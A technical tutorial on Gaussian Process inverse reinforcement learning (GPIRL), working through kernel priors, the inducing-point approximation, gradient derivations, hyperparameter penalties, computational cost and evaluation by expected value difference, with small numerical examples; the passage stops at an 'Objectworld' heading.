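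The first term of the variance is the uncertainty before any reward is known, and the second is how much the known rewards reduce it. The reduction depends on the features of the states whose rewards are known, but not on the rewards themselves. For a state unlike any of these, k* is close to 0, so the prediction is close to the prior, which has mean 0 and variance β.

Suppose driving fast on a road without police has a reward of 1 and driving slowly has a reward of 0 with or without police. The prediction for driving fast near police then depends on the relevance weight of the police feature:

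| Relevance weight of police | Predicted reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

With a weight of 0, the police feature has no effect on the kernel, so driving fast near police must have the same reward as driving fast elsewhere. With a weight of 4, the rewards of the two states are almost uncorrelated under the prior, and the learner has to infer the reward for speeding near police from the demonstrations. Learning Λ therefore means learning which features matter to the expert.

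The weights also determine how quickly the reward can change. A weight of 1/ℓ² corresponds to a length-scale of ℓ. By a formula that Rasmussen and Williams quote, a random function from this prior in one dimension crosses zero going upward once every 2πℓ units on average, which is 6.3 units for a weight of 1 and 3.1 for a weight of 4.

### What the prior assumes

The prior assumes that the reward depends only on the features, so two states with the same features have the same reward. It also assumes that states with similar weighted features have similar rewards. Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* that the quality of the features therefore limits the quality of the predictions, so they added a second layer of GPs to learn better features.

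Because Λ is diagonal, the kernel can discard a feature but not a combination of features. Suppose the features are a car's own speed and the speed of traffic, and the driver cares only about the difference. Driving at 60 in traffic moving at 50 should then be equivalent to driving at 100 in traffic moving at 90, but the kernel treats the two states as far apart unless both weights are small. Rasmussen and Williams describe kernels that can represent such combinations by replacing Λ with a full matrix, but these kernels have more parameters to learn.

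On a finite set of states with distinct features and positive weights, this kernel gives every possible reward a positive density, so enough evidence can overcome the prior. But some rewards, including those with a sharp threshold, need much more evidence than others. Suppose the only feature is the distance to the nearest police car in car-lengths, with β and the relevance weight both 1. The rewards at two distances d apart then differ with variance 2(1 − exp(−½d²)). For distances one car-length apart, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.89, so a change of 1 in the reward is unremarkable. Between 1.95 and 2.05 car-lengths, the standard deviation is only 0.10, so a jump of 1 is ten standard deviations.

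An isolated exception is improbable for the same reason. If the states half a unit to either side of a given state both have a reward of 0, that state's reward has a standard deviation of 0.17.

A larger relevance weight makes sharp jumps in reward more likely everywhere. With a weight of 100, a jump of 1 over a tenth of a car-length becomes ordinary, but rewards half a car-length apart become practically independent. The learner could then infer almost nothing about the reward at 5.5 car-lengths from what the driver does at 5.

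This kernel is called the squared exponential, and every function in its prior has infinitely many derivatives, according to *The Kernel Cookbook*. Rasmussen and Williams report that the statistician Michael Stein considers such smoothness unrealistic for many physical processes and recommends the rougher Matérn kernels. Under the roughest common one, exp(−d), the jump of 1 over a tenth of a car-length is only 2.3 standard deviations. But functions in that kernel's prior are rough at every distance, whereas the driver's reward has one sharp edge and is otherwise regular.

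### The warped kernel

Levine and colleagues handle thresholds by passing each feature through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, before applying the kernel:

w(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − m) / ℓ))

Each feature has its own centre m and scale ℓ, which here is the width of the sigmoid's slope, and both are learned along with Λ. The sigmoid stretches small differences near m and compresses large ones far from it. With m = 2 and ℓ = 0.02, distances of 1.95 and 2.05 car-lengths become 0.08 and 0.92, while 3 and 10 car-lengths both become 1.00. If β is 1 and the relevance weight is 4, the covariance between 1.95 and 2.05 car-lengths is 0.24, so the reward can easily jump between them, while the covariance between 3 and 10 car-lengths is practically 1.

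The reward can rise, fall or do both near the sigmoid's centre, because the sigmoid changes only how finely the kernel distinguishes between states.

Warping each feature with one sigmoid gives it only one region of high resolution. A driver who wants to stay between 2 and 4 car-lengths behind the next car has two thresholds in one feature, and the warped kernel can sharpen only one of them. This limitation hardly affects the police task, which has one threshold for distance and one for speed. A yes-or-no feature such as "police within two car-lengths" would make the warping unnecessary, because its values on either side of the threshold are a full unit apart.

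### The linear reward as a special case

The older model, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features, is also a Gaussian process if the weights have a Gaussian prior. Suppose the weights are independent, each with mean 0 and variance σ². Sums of Gaussian variables are Gaussian, so the rewards of any set of states are jointly Gaussian. When two such sums are multiplied and averaged, the products of different weights average to 0 and the squares average to σ², which leaves

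k(x, x′) = σ² (x₁x′₁ + … + xₖx′ₖ)

This is the linear kernel. A constant term in the reward adds a constant to it.

The linear kernel cannot represent the driver's rule. Given the same three known rewards of 0, 1 and 0, and a constant term, it predicts a reward of exactly 1 for driving fast near police, with a variance of 0, so no demonstration can change the prediction. GPIRL's kernel with both relevance weights at 1 predicts 0.61 with a standard deviation of 0.63. A true reward of −1 would be surprising, at 2.5 standard deviations below this prediction, but the learner could still discover it.

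The linear kernel has an advantage outside the range of the data. If the reward rises steadily with speed, a linear model fitted to moderate speeds extrapolates correctly to high ones, whereas the squared exponential model's prediction returns to 0. The sum of two kernels is also a kernel, so adding these two gives a model of the reward as a linear trend plus smooth departures from it.

### The most probable reward and the kernel's norm

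With the kernel held fixed, taking logarithms in Bayes' rule gives

log P(r | D) = log P(D | r) − ½ rᵀK⁻¹r + constant

The MAP estimate is the reward r that maximises the posterior. It balances fitting the demonstrations against keeping rᵀK⁻¹r small, and this quantity also has a non-probabilistic interpretation.

Kanagawa and colleagues describe how every kernel defines its own space of functions. The space contains all weighted sums of the form f(x) = Σ cᵢ k(x, xᵢ), together with their limits, and the squared norm of such a sum is

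‖f‖² = Σ Σ cᵢ cⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

For the squared exponential kernel, functions that change sharply between similar points have a large norm. The inner product that induces this norm satisfies ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩ = f(x) for any function f in the space.

Many functions in the space take given values r at the n states of an MDP. The GP's conditional mean, m(x) = k*ᵀK⁻¹r, is one of them, and it is a weighted sum of kernels with coefficients c = K⁻¹r. Its squared norm is therefore cᵀKc = rᵀK⁻¹r. Any other function with the same values is m + g, where g is 0 at all n states. The inner product of m and g is Σ cᵢ g(xᵢ) = 0, so the squared norm of m + g is ‖m‖² + ‖g‖², which is larger than that of m alone. The penalty in the MAP estimate is thus half the smallest squared norm that any function with those rewards can have, and the MAP reward function is the one that minimises

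−log P(D | r) + ½‖r‖²

This problem contains no probability distribution over rewards, so someone who does not believe in the prior can still solve it. Kernel methods solve the same kind of problem with other measures of fit. If the data were noisy measurements of the reward, −log P(D | r) would be a sum of squared errors and the method would be kernel ridge regression, whose solution is the posterior mean of a GP. In *Bayesian Interpretations of Regularization*, Frogner interprets a general loss plus a norm penalty as a likelihood times a prior. He includes non-Gaussian likelihoods, and the likelihood of actions is non-Gaussian. For the linear kernel, the penalty is the sum of the squared weights divided by 2σ². As σ² grows, the penalty vanishes, leaving the unpenalised likelihood of Ziebart and colleagues' original method.

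We can weigh the penalty directly against the evidence. In the four driving states, with β and both relevance weights at 1, a reward of 1 for speeding everywhere has a squared norm of 1.97. Changing the reward for speeding near police to −1 raises the squared norm to 8.04. For this second reward to become the MAP estimate, the demonstrations must be at least 21 times as probable under it as under the first.

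The penalty also determines which reward is chosen when several explain the behaviour equally well, such as rewards that differ by a constant. Shifting "1 for fast, 0 for slow" to ½ and −½ reduces the squared norm from 1.97 to 1.58. MAP estimation therefore selects the shifted version over the original, and its negative reward for driving slowly doesn't imply that the driver dislikes driving slowly. Similarly, if every recorded action is the best one available, the likelihood keeps increasing as the rewards grow, because larger rewards imply a more reliable expert. Only the penalty limits the size of the inferred rewards, which therefore depends partly on β.

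The MAP reward is smoother than a typical draw from the prior. For a random draw at n states, rᵀK⁻¹r averages n, so it grows without limit as states are added. Kanagawa and colleagues note that when the kernel's function space is infinite-dimensional, a draw from the GP lies outside it with probability one, although under suitable conditions the draw belongs to a slightly larger space. A smooth MAP estimate is therefore weak evidence that the expert's real reward is smooth.

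### Fit against complexity

The norm is useful for comparing rewards under one kernel. To choose β and Λ, which are hyperparameters, the learner needs the whole log density of the rewards:

log p(r | β, Λ) = −½ rᵀK⁻¹r − ½ log |K| − (n/2) log 2π

Levine and colleagues label the first term a penalty for poor fit and the second a penalty for complexity on their conference poster. Fit here means how well the rewards agree with the kernel. The likelihood separately measures how well they agree with the demonstrations.

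The determinant |K| measures how widely the prior spreads its probability over possible rewards. A kernel with large relevance weights allows almost any combination of rewards, so it can give none of them a high density. A kernel with small weights concentrates on rewards that barely vary and gives those a high density, but it heavily penalises any others. The four driving states show the balance, with β and the weight on speed fixed at 1 and the constant third term left out:

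| Reward for driving fast | Weight on police | Fit term | Complexity term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 everywhere | 0.25 | −0.84 | 1.97 | 1.1 |
| 1 everywhere | 4 | −1.39 | 0.48 | −0.9 |
| 1, but −1 near police | 0.25 | −13.46 | 1.97 | −11.5 |
| 1, but −1 near police | 4 | −1.83 | 0.48 | −1.4 |

If the demonstrations suggest that the driver speeds past police cars, the density of the rewards is about eight times as high under the small weight as under the large one. If they suggest that the driver slows down, the density is about 25,000 times as high under the large weight. The learner can thus discard irrelevant features without testing each one separately.

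In ordinary GP regression, the corresponding formula is the log marginal likelihood, which averages over all functions that could have produced the data. Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, describes it as an automatic Occam's razor that avoids overfitting. Levine and colleagues also call the density above a log marginal likelihood, but it does not have the same guarantee against overfitting, because the rewards in IRL are not observed data.

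### Learning a function without seeing its values

Ordinary GP regression starts from pairs of inputs and noisy outputs, such as floor areas and house prices. Each output is direct evidence about the function's value at one input. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σₙ², the posterior is another GP whose mean has the closed form k*ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y, where y lists the outputs and I is the identity matrix.

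In IRL the learner observes only actions, not rewards or noisy versions of them, and each action depends on the rewards of many states. The likelihood of the actions is not a Gaussian function of the rewards, and Jin and colleagues note that averaging it over all rewards is therefore intractable. GPIRL instead searches jointly for the hyperparameters and the most probable rewards at a limited set of points.

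That freedom lets the IRL learner shrink the rewards and the kernel together, whereas in regression the outputs are fixed, so a kernel scaled for much smaller values fits them badly. If the learner divides β by 10 and every reward by √10, the fit term stays the same, while for four states the complexity term rises by 2 log 10, or 4.6. It can repeat this step indefinitely. The likelihood of the demonstrations may fall as the rewards shrink, but never below a fixed limit, because an expert with no reward still chooses each action with equal probability. Without a safeguard, the optimum is therefore the all-zero reward, the same degenerate answer that Ng and Russell had to exclude in 2000. Levine and colleagues add a prior on the hyperparameters to prevent it.

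## How the GPIRL algorithm fits a reward to demonstrations

GPIRL learns the reward at a limited number of points in feature space, called inducing points, and uses the Gaussian process to infer the reward everywhere else. The positions of the inducing points, Xᵤ, stay fixed. The algorithm adjusts the rewards at those points, u, and the hyperparameters θ, which are the variance β and the relevance weights in Λ.

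### The joint probability

Levine and colleagues look for the u and θ that are most probable given the demonstrations D. By Bayes' rule, these are the values that maximise

P(D, u, θ | Xᵤ) = [ ∫ P(D | r) P(r | u, θ, Xᵤ) dr ] × P(u, θ | Xᵤ)

where r lists the rewards of all states in the MDP. The last factor is the prior, which combines the GP density of u with a prior on the hyperparameters. Inside the integral, P(D | r) is the likelihood of the entropy-regularised expert's actions, and P(r | u, θ, Xᵤ) is the distribution of all the rewards when the rewards at the inducing points are u. The integral therefore averages the likelihood over every reward function that is compatible with u.

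Let Kᵤᵤ hold the covariances between inducing points and Kᵣᵣ those between states. Kᵣᵤ holds the covariances between the two groups, with a row for each inducing point and a column for each state. The GP's prediction formulas apply to all states at once, so r has a Gaussian distribution given u, with

mean = Kᵣᵤᵀ Kᵤᵤ⁻¹ u

covariance = Kᵣᵣ − Kᵣᵤᵀ Kᵤᵤ⁻¹ Kᵣᵤ

The integral has no closed form because the likelihood is not Gaussian. Even for a single action, the likelihood is a softmax, the exponential of one Q-value divided by the sum of the exponentials of all of them. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), no analytic expression exists for a softmax over jointly Gaussian variables. For sequences of actions, calculating P(D | r) also requires a planning algorithm to find the soft values, as Arenz points out in *Inverse Optimal Control*, so evaluating the integrand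 means running that algorithm. Trying every combination of reward values is infeasible too, because with 100 states and 10 trial values for each reward, a learner would have to solve 10¹⁰⁰ planning problems.

### Removing the integral

Levine and colleagues remove the integral by setting the variance of the rewards given u to zero. The rewards of all states are then exactly equal to their mean:

r = Kᵣᵤᵀ Kᵤᵤ⁻¹ u

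Only one reward function is now compatible with each u, so there is nothing left to average. Taking logarithms gives the objective that GPIRL maximises:

log P(D | r = Kᵣᵤᵀ Kᵤᵤ⁻¹ u) + log P(u, θ | Xᵤ)

The first term measures how well the reward explains the demonstrations. The second measures how plausible the inducing rewards and the kernel are:

log P(u, θ | Xᵤ) = −½ uᵀKᵤᵤ⁻¹u − ½ log |Kᵤᵤ| − (n/2) log 2π + log P(θ | Xᵤ)

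where n is the number of inducing points.

The approximation comes from research on faster GP regression, where it is called the deterministic training conditional. Oh's lecture slides, *Gaussian Process Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list it alongside several alternatives. One of these, the fully independent training conditional, keeps each point's variance and ignores only the correlations between points. Jin and colleagues use that version for the extra layer of features in their model but keep GPIRL's zero variance for the reward, because zero variance makes the likelihood tractable.

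If every state is an inducing point, the approximation is exact, because u contains all the rewards. With fewer points, it ignores the remaining uncertainty about rewards at the other states. Levine and colleagues consider it particularly appropriate for GPIRL, since the most likely reward in a new environment has the same form as this mean. That is a good reason to use the mean for prediction after learning, but it doesn't show that ignoring the variance during learning is harmless.

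Another option is to keep the variance and approximate the posterior. *Variational Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Dilkas, 2019) fits a Gaussian distribution to u and keeps the GP's distribution of r given u. The soft values must then be averaged over many reward functions, and Dilkas proved that the derivative of this average, where it exists, equals the average of the derivatives.

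### A choice between two states

In a minimal example, an agent picks either state 1 or state 2, collects that state's reward, and stops. There is no discounting and λ = 1. Both rewards have a prior variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5. The agent chose state 1 in 8 of 10 recorded trials. Both states are inducing points, so r = u, and the kernel is fixed.

The probability of choosing state 1 depends only on the difference d = r₁ − r₂:

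p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Without a prior, the maximum likelihood estimate of p is the observed 80%. The odds are then 4 to 1, so the estimate of d is log 4 ≈ 1.386.

Under the prior, the difference has variance 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the GP term subtracts ½d² from the log-likelihood. The prior also centres the two rewards on zero. The MAP estimate maximises

8 log p + 2 log(1 − p) − ½d²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 8 − 10p = d, whose solution is d = 0.897. The rewards are therefore about 0.45 and −0.45, and the predicted chance of choosing state 1 is 71%.

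The prior pulls the estimate about a third of the way towards zero. If the agent had chosen state 1 in 80 of 100 trials, the MAP estimate would be 1.31, much closer to the maximum likelihood estimate. If it had chosen state 1 in all 10 trials, the maximum likelihood estimate would be infinite, while the MAP estimate would be 1.63.

A third state, which the agent never had the chance to pick, has covariances of 0.6 and 0.1 with states 1 and 2. In the formula for the mean, the known rewards get weights of 0.73 and −0.27, so the predicted reward of state 3 is also 0.45. State 3 resembles state 1 much more than it resembles state 2, and the negative weight again corrects for the overlap between states 1 and 2.

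The example also shows the effect of the zero-variance approximation. If state 1 is the only inducing point, the mean fixes r₂ at exactly half of r₁, so the algorithm can make state 1 more attractive only by raising both rewards. The best fit is r₁ = 0.93 and r₂ = 0.46, which predicts that the agent chooses state 1 only 61% of the time. Compared with the full solution, r₂ has the opposite sign and r₁ is twice as large. An algorithm that kept the variance could have attributed part of the difference to state 2's own reward.

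### How the likelihood depends on each reward

For a single choice, the equation is easy to solve. In a larger MDP, GPIRL has to approach the maximum step by step using the gradient, which measures how the objective changes with each unknown. GPIRL calculates the gradient starting with g(x), the rate at which the log-likelihood changes with the reward of a state x.

With λ = 1, the log-likelihood is the sum of Q(s, a) − V(s) over the recorded pairs. Differentiating the soft equations for Q and V gives

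∂Q(s, a)/∂r(x) = 1[s = x] + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) ∂V(s′)/∂r(x)

∂V(s)/∂r(x) = Σ π(a | s) ∂Q(s, a)/∂r(x)

where 1[s = x] is 1 if s and x are the same state and 0 otherwise. The policy appears in the second equation because the derivative of log Σ exp(Q(s, a)) with respect to one Q-value is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), the probability of that action.

These are the ordinary equations for the value of a policy in an MDP whose only reward is 1 in state x. The derivative of V(s) is therefore the expected discounted number of visits to x when the agent starts in s and follows the current policy. Call this number M(s, x). The derivative of Q(s, a) is the same count for an agent that takes action a first. This gives

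g(x) = Σ [ visits to x after taking a in s − M(s, x) ]

where the sum runs over the recorded pairs (s, a). If the expert's actions lead to a state more often than the current policy does, raising that state's reward makes the demonstrations more probable.

In the three-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, suppose the demonstrations contain one move right from each cell and the algorithm starts with a reward of zero everywhere. The current policy then goes left or right with equal probability. An agent following this policy from cell 2 can expect 3.10 discounted visits to cell 3, or 3.92 if it goes right first. The recorded move from cell 2 therefore contributes the difference, 0.82, to the derivative for cell 3. The three moves together give a gradient of −1.64 for cell 1, 0 for cell 2 and 1.64 for cell 3, so the first step lowers the reward of cell 1 and raises that of cell 3.

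The derivatives add up to zero, because adding the same constant to every reward leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged.

The algorithm doesn't need to calculate M for every pair of states. Let c(x) be the number of times x occurs as a recorded state. Let b(s) be c(s) minus γ times the number of arrivals in s that the transition probabilities predict for the recorded actions. Collecting terms gives

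g(x) = c(x) − m(x)

where m(x) = Σ b(s) M(s, x), summed over all states s. The numbers m(x) solve one system of linear equations with an unknown for each state:

m(x) = b(x) + γ Σ m(s) π(a | s) T(x | s, a)

The sum here runs over all states s and actions a.

Gleave and Toyer derive a simpler gradient, which is the expert's average discounted visits minus those of the current policy from the same starting states. Their derivation weights later actions less and replaces the expected next state with the one that occurred. They warn that this replacement is valid only if the recorded transitions match the transition probabilities, which may not be true of a finite sample, although the approximation is reasonable for large sets of demonstrations. With only a few short demonstrations and actions that often have unintended results, the simpler gradient could raise the reward of a state that the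 expert reached by luck. The formula for g(x) above avoids this because it averages over all the states a recorded action could have led to.

### From state rewards to the unknowns

The rewards of the states depend on u through r = Kᵣᵤᵀ Kᵤᵤ⁻¹ u, so the chain rule passes the gradient back to the inducing rewards. With the contribution of the GP term, −Kᵤᵤ⁻¹u, the derivative of the whole objective is

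∂L/∂u = Kᵤᵤ⁻¹ (Kᵣᵤ g − u)

This is zero when u = Kᵣᵤ g. So at the best u for a given kernel, the reward at each inducing point is the sum, over all states, of the point's covariance with the state times the remaining mismatch in visits to that state. In the two-state example, the agent chose state 1 eight times, while the MAP policy would choose it 7.1 times on average. The mismatch is 0.897 for state 1 and −0.897 for state 2, and the reward of state 1 is 1 × 0.897 − 0.5 × 0.897 = 0.45. Unless u is zero, some mismatch remains at the optimum, because it balances the prior's pull on the rewards toward zero.

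The table shows how the two forces change the rewards under plain gradient steps. Each step adds 0.1 times the net force to the reward of state 1, and the reward of state 2 is always the negative of state 1's.

| Step | Reward of state 1 | Chance of choosing it | Push from the data | Pull from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 3.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 65% | 1.54 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 69% | 1.12 | 0.79 |
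| 3 | 0.43 | 70% | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Limit | 0.45 | 71% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A hyperparameter affects the objective in two ways. It changes the rewards of the states, because both kernel matrices depend on it, and it changes the GP density of u. Write α for Kᵤᵤ⁻¹u, and ∂K for the derivative of a kernel matrix with respect to one hyperparameter θⱼ. Then

∂L/∂θⱼ = gᵀ(∂Kᵣᵤᵀ α − Kᵣᵤᵀ Kᵤᵤ⁻¹ ∂Kᵤᵤ α) + ½ αᵀ ∂Kᵤᵤ α − ½ tr(Kᵤᵤ⁻¹ ∂Kᵤᵤ) + ∂log P(θ | Xᵤ)/∂θⱼ

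where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For the variance β, each entry of ∂K is the kernel value divided by β. For a relevance weight, it is the kernel value times −½ times the squared difference in that feature, apart from a small noise correction. A feature therefore gains weight if separating states by that feature allows rewards that explain the demonstrations better, by more than the other terms charge for it.

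One full iteration looks like this:

```
Fixed:   T, γ, the features of all states, the demonstrations D, Xu
Current: u, β, Λ

1. Build Kuu and Kru from the kernel.
2. α = Kuu⁻¹ u
   r = Kruᵀ α
3. Repeat until V stops changing:
       Q(s,a) = r(s) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s')
       V(s)   = log Σ exp(Q(s,a))
   π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))
4. L = Σ over D of [Q(s,a) − V(s)]
       − ½ uᵀα − ½ log|Kuu| + log P(θ|Xu)
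5. Count c and b from D, then solve for m under π.
   g = c − m
6. Gradient for u:  Kuu⁻¹ (Kru g − u)
   Gradient for β and Λ:  the formula for ∂L/∂θj
7. Give L and its gradient to the optimiser,
   which proposes new values of u, β and Λ.
```

The algorithm repeats these steps until the objective stops improving. It then returns the reward r, which a planner can use to calculate a policy for the original environment. To calculate rewards in a new environment, the algorithm needs only the features of the new states, the inducing points and the learned u, β and Λ.

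### Two ways for the kernel to collapse

The objective described so far has no sensible maximum because the term −½ log |Kᵤᵤ| grows without limit as the determinant approaches zero.

This happens if two inducing points become indistinguishable. Suppose two points differ only in the colour of the nearest car, and the relevance weight of colour falls to zero. The two points then have identical rows in Kᵤᵤ, so the matrix is singular, meaning that its determinant is zero. Discarding the feature would therefore add an infinite bonus to the objective, whatever the demonstrations show. Levine and colleagues explain on their poster that ordinary GP regression avoids the problem because it adds measurement noise to the diagonal of the matrix. GPIRL has no measurements and learns noiseless rewards, so there is no natural reason to add such noise.

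Their solution is to add noise to the positions of the inducing points instead. If each feature value has an independent error with variance σ², the expected squared difference between two points grows by 2σ² in every feature. The kernel becomes

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = β exp(−½ (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ Λ (xᵢ − xⱼ) − 1[i ≠ j] σ² tr(Λ))

The covariance between two different points is now always slightly lower than the variance. Levine and colleagues fixed 2σ² at 0.01 because learning it made no significant difference. If the relevance weights add up to 2, two points with identical features have a correlation of 0.99 instead of 1, and with β = 1 the determinant of their covariance matrix is 0.02 instead of 0.

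The noise doesn't prevent the all-zero reward if all the relevance weights shrink together, because tr(Λ) then goes to zero too. It also doesn't stop β from shrinking. In both cases, the rewards can shrink toward zero along with the kernel.

To block this route, Levine and colleagues added a term to the log prior on the hyperparameters:

−½ tr(Kᵤᵤ⁻²) = −½ Σ [Kᵤᵤ⁻¹]ᵢⱼ²

The sum runs over all entries of the inverse matrix, which become very large when one inducing reward is almost determined by the others. Levine and colleagues call these entries partial correlations. The usual definition rescales them to lie between −1 and 1, but the rescaled values would not work here because they do not change when β shrinks.

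For two inducing points with β = 1, the bonus and the penalty compare as follows:

| Correlation | Bonus from −½ log \|Kᵤᵤ\| | Penalty ½ tr(Kᵤᵤ⁻²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 1.96 | 5,000 |

The bonus grows logarithmically and the penalty grows as a power, so the penalty always eventually exceeds the bonus. The same happens as the variance shrinks. With a single inducing point and β = 0.1, the bonus is 1.15 and the penalty is 50.

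The penalty also influences the kernel in ordinary cases. If the inducing points are uncorrelated and their rewards are close to zero, the bonus and the penalty balance at β = 1.41, which is the variance GPIRL would choose without the demonstrations. This variance is much higher when inducing points are close together. For two points with identical features and relevance weights that add up to 2, it is about 100. The algorithm can also reduce the penalty by raising the relevance weights, which makes nearby points less correlated and the reward less smooth. The scale and smoothness of the inferred reward therefore depend partly on where the designer put the inducing points.

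Priors do not usually depend on the positions of the inputs in this way. Levine and colleagues defend the choice on the grounds that GPIRL's inducing points are part of the algorithm rather than data, and that their positions are fixed in advance. That makes the prior legitimate as a technical device, but it is hard to interpret as a belief about what the expert wants.

### Discarding irrelevant features

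The remaining part of the log prior is a penalty on the relevance weights,

−Σ log(Λₖₖ + 1)

with one term for each feature k. Its slope is steepest at zero and flattens as the weight grows. Raising a weight from 0 to 1 costs 0.69, while raising it from 9 to 10 costs only 0.10. Two features with a weight of 1 each cost 1.39 together, whereas a single feature with a weight of 2 costs 1.10. The penalty therefore favours a few features with large weights over many with small ones. Levine and colleagues report that a variety of penalties are suitable but that this one gave the best results.

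The designer has to put the features on comparable scales for this to work. If one distance is in metres and another in kilometres, the second needs a relevance weight a million times as large to have the same effect, which increases the penalty. The positional noise also requires comparable scales because σ² is the same for every feature, so noise that is negligible for a distance in metres would be too large for one in kilometres.

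### Searching for the maximum

Levine and colleagues maximise the objective with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method. Plain gradient ascent follows the steepest slope and can be slow when the objective is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. L-BFGS adjusts its steps using an estimate of the curvature, which it computes from the last few steps and gradients. It can handle many unknowns because it stores only those steps and gradients instead of building a matrix of second derivatives.

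Like other methods that follow a slope upwards, L-BFGS can stop at a local optimum, a peak that is not the highest. Levine and colleagues attribute this risk to learning the hyperparameters, because two different kernels may each fit the demonstrations fairly well while the kernels between them fit worse.

The posterior over rewards can have several peaks even if the kernel is fixed. Suppose a driver chooses between a road to one town and a road that forks towards two others, and the recording always stops before the fork. The three towns have independent rewards with prior variance 1, λ is 1, and there is no discounting. If the driver takes the forking road 1,000 times out of 1,000, the MAP estimate gives one of the two towns beyond the fork a reward of 2.8 and the other 0.2. Nothing in the data distinguishes these two towns, so the opposite assignment is an equally high peak, and the algorithm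 returns whichever one it reaches. Giving both towns the same reward is less probable, because the prior favours one large reward over two moderately large ones that would explain the choices equally well.

The warped kernel, which passes each feature through a sigmoid to allow for sharp thresholds, makes the search harder. Once a sigmoid is narrow, moving its centre slightly has almost no effect on the kernel at points further away. If the true threshold is at 2 car-lengths and the algorithm has settled on a sigmoid centred at 5 with a scale of 0.02, the gradient will not guide the centre towards 2. Levine and colleagues therefore place additional priors on the centres and scales, and run the optimisation several times from random starting points. They found these restarts necessary to reach a good optimum consistently. They published the details of the restarts and the full derivatives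 in a supplement, together with their MATLAB code.

The warped kernel also needs its own form of the positional noise. A sigmoid is flat far from its centre, so noise in the original feature barely changes the warped value there. Two points in such a region could again become indistinguishable. An extra learned parameter for each feature adds noise in these flat regions.

### Choosing the inducing points

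The ideal number of inducing points depends on the complexity of the reward, not the size of the MDP. For example, Levine and colleagues note that two well-placed points can represent a reward with two constant regions. But the reward is unknown in advance, so the points have to cover the feature space well enough to represent whatever the reward turns out to be.

In their experiments, Levine and colleagues used the features of every state the expert visited as inducing points, then added random other states to reach the number they wanted. Visited states are a sensible choice because the demonstrations contain the most information about their rewards. The random states matter because they can cover states that the expert avoids. If no inducing point is near an avoided state, the mean formula sets its reward to roughly zero, and the algorithm can explain the avoidance only by raising the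 rewards of other states.

Levine and Koltun (2012) kept the same GP prior and hyperparameter penalties in a later algorithm, described in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, and placed the inducing points on the expert's paths. In their two-layer model, Jin and colleagues started the reward layer's inducing points at random positions and learned those positions along with the rest of the model. Fewer points are needed when they are well placed, but learning their positions adds unknowns to a search that already has local optima. It would also undermine Levine and colleagues' argument for their hyperparameter prior, because that argument depends on the positions being fixed.

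### What each iteration costs

Building Kᵤᵤ takes time proportional to the number of features times the square of the number of inducing points, and inverting it takes time proportional to the cube of that number. GPIRL has to do both in every iteration because the hyperparameters change. The number of states affects only Kᵣᵤ, which grows in proportion to it. According to Jin and colleagues, using inducing points reduces the total from n³ to nK² operations, for n states and K inducing points. For a 32 by 32 grid with 1,024 states and 64 inducing points, that is a reduction from about 1.1 billion to about 4 million, a factor of 256.

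Inducing points don't reduce the computation needed for planning, because the third step of each iteration still solves the soft equations for the whole MDP. If each of five actions on the grid can lead to five cells, one pass of soft value iteration takes about 26,000 multiplications, and 100 passes take 2.6 million. A similar calculation gives the visits for the gradient. Inverting the 64 by 64 kernel matrix takes only about 260,000 operations, so planning requires more computation even on this small grid. Each random restart repeats the entire search.

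Levine and Koltun observe that learning a reward takes much more computation than planning with a known one when the planning problem is solved inside the learning loop. The computation becomes prohibitive when the state has many dimensions. If each dimension is divided into 10 values, 4 dimensions give 10,000 possible states and 8 give 100 million. Arenz therefore considers GPIRL infeasible for continuous or high-dimensional state spaces.

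Planning also requires the transition probabilities T, which are used to compute both the soft values and the expected visits. GPIRL cannot learn them from the demonstrations, so the designer has to supply a model of the environment. If that model is wrong, the algorithm adjusts the reward to compensate. Suppose cars slide on an icy road, but the model gives them perfect grip. A driver who brakes early to avoid sliding past a junction will then appear to like driving slowly near junctions.

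## How well GPIRL recovers rewards, and when its features fail it

Most tests of GPIRL use artificial worlds in which the researchers know the true reward. Levine and colleagues measured how well an agent does when it acts on the learned reward. Comparing the learned and true rewards state by state would be misleading, because rewards that differ only by a constant or in scale lead to the same optimal behaviour.

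### Expected value difference and the transfer test

The expected value difference is the amount of true reward an agent loses by following the policy that is optimal for the learned reward:

EVD = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ) | π* ] − E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ) | π̂ ]

Here r is the true reward, π* is the optimal policy for it, and π̂ is the optimal policy for the learned reward. A score of 0 means the learned reward is as useful as the true one for choosing actions.

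Errors in the learned reward affect the score only if they change the policy, so a slightly larger error can make the score jump. In the three-cell corridor with a charger in cell 3, a learned reward of 100 at the charger scores 0, as does a reward of 1. If the learner also gives cell 1 a reward of 0.5 by mistake, going right is still optimal everywhere and the score is still 0. But if the mistaken reward is 0.95, staying in cell 1 is optimal under the learned reward, so a robot that starts there never reaches the charger and loses all 8.1 units of true reward.

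A learner can also get a perfect score with a reward that depends on the wrong feature. Suppose it has two features, the distance to the charger and the distance to the right-hand wall. The charger is next to that wall, so a reward for being near the wall gets a perfect score of 0. If someone moves the charger to cell 1, a robot following the same reward moves away from the charger and loses an average of 8.7 units across the three starting cells.

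The transfer test detects such errors. After the algorithm learned a reward in one environment, Levine and colleagues applied that reward to the features of four new, randomly generated environments without further demonstrations. They repeated each test eight times.

### Objectworld

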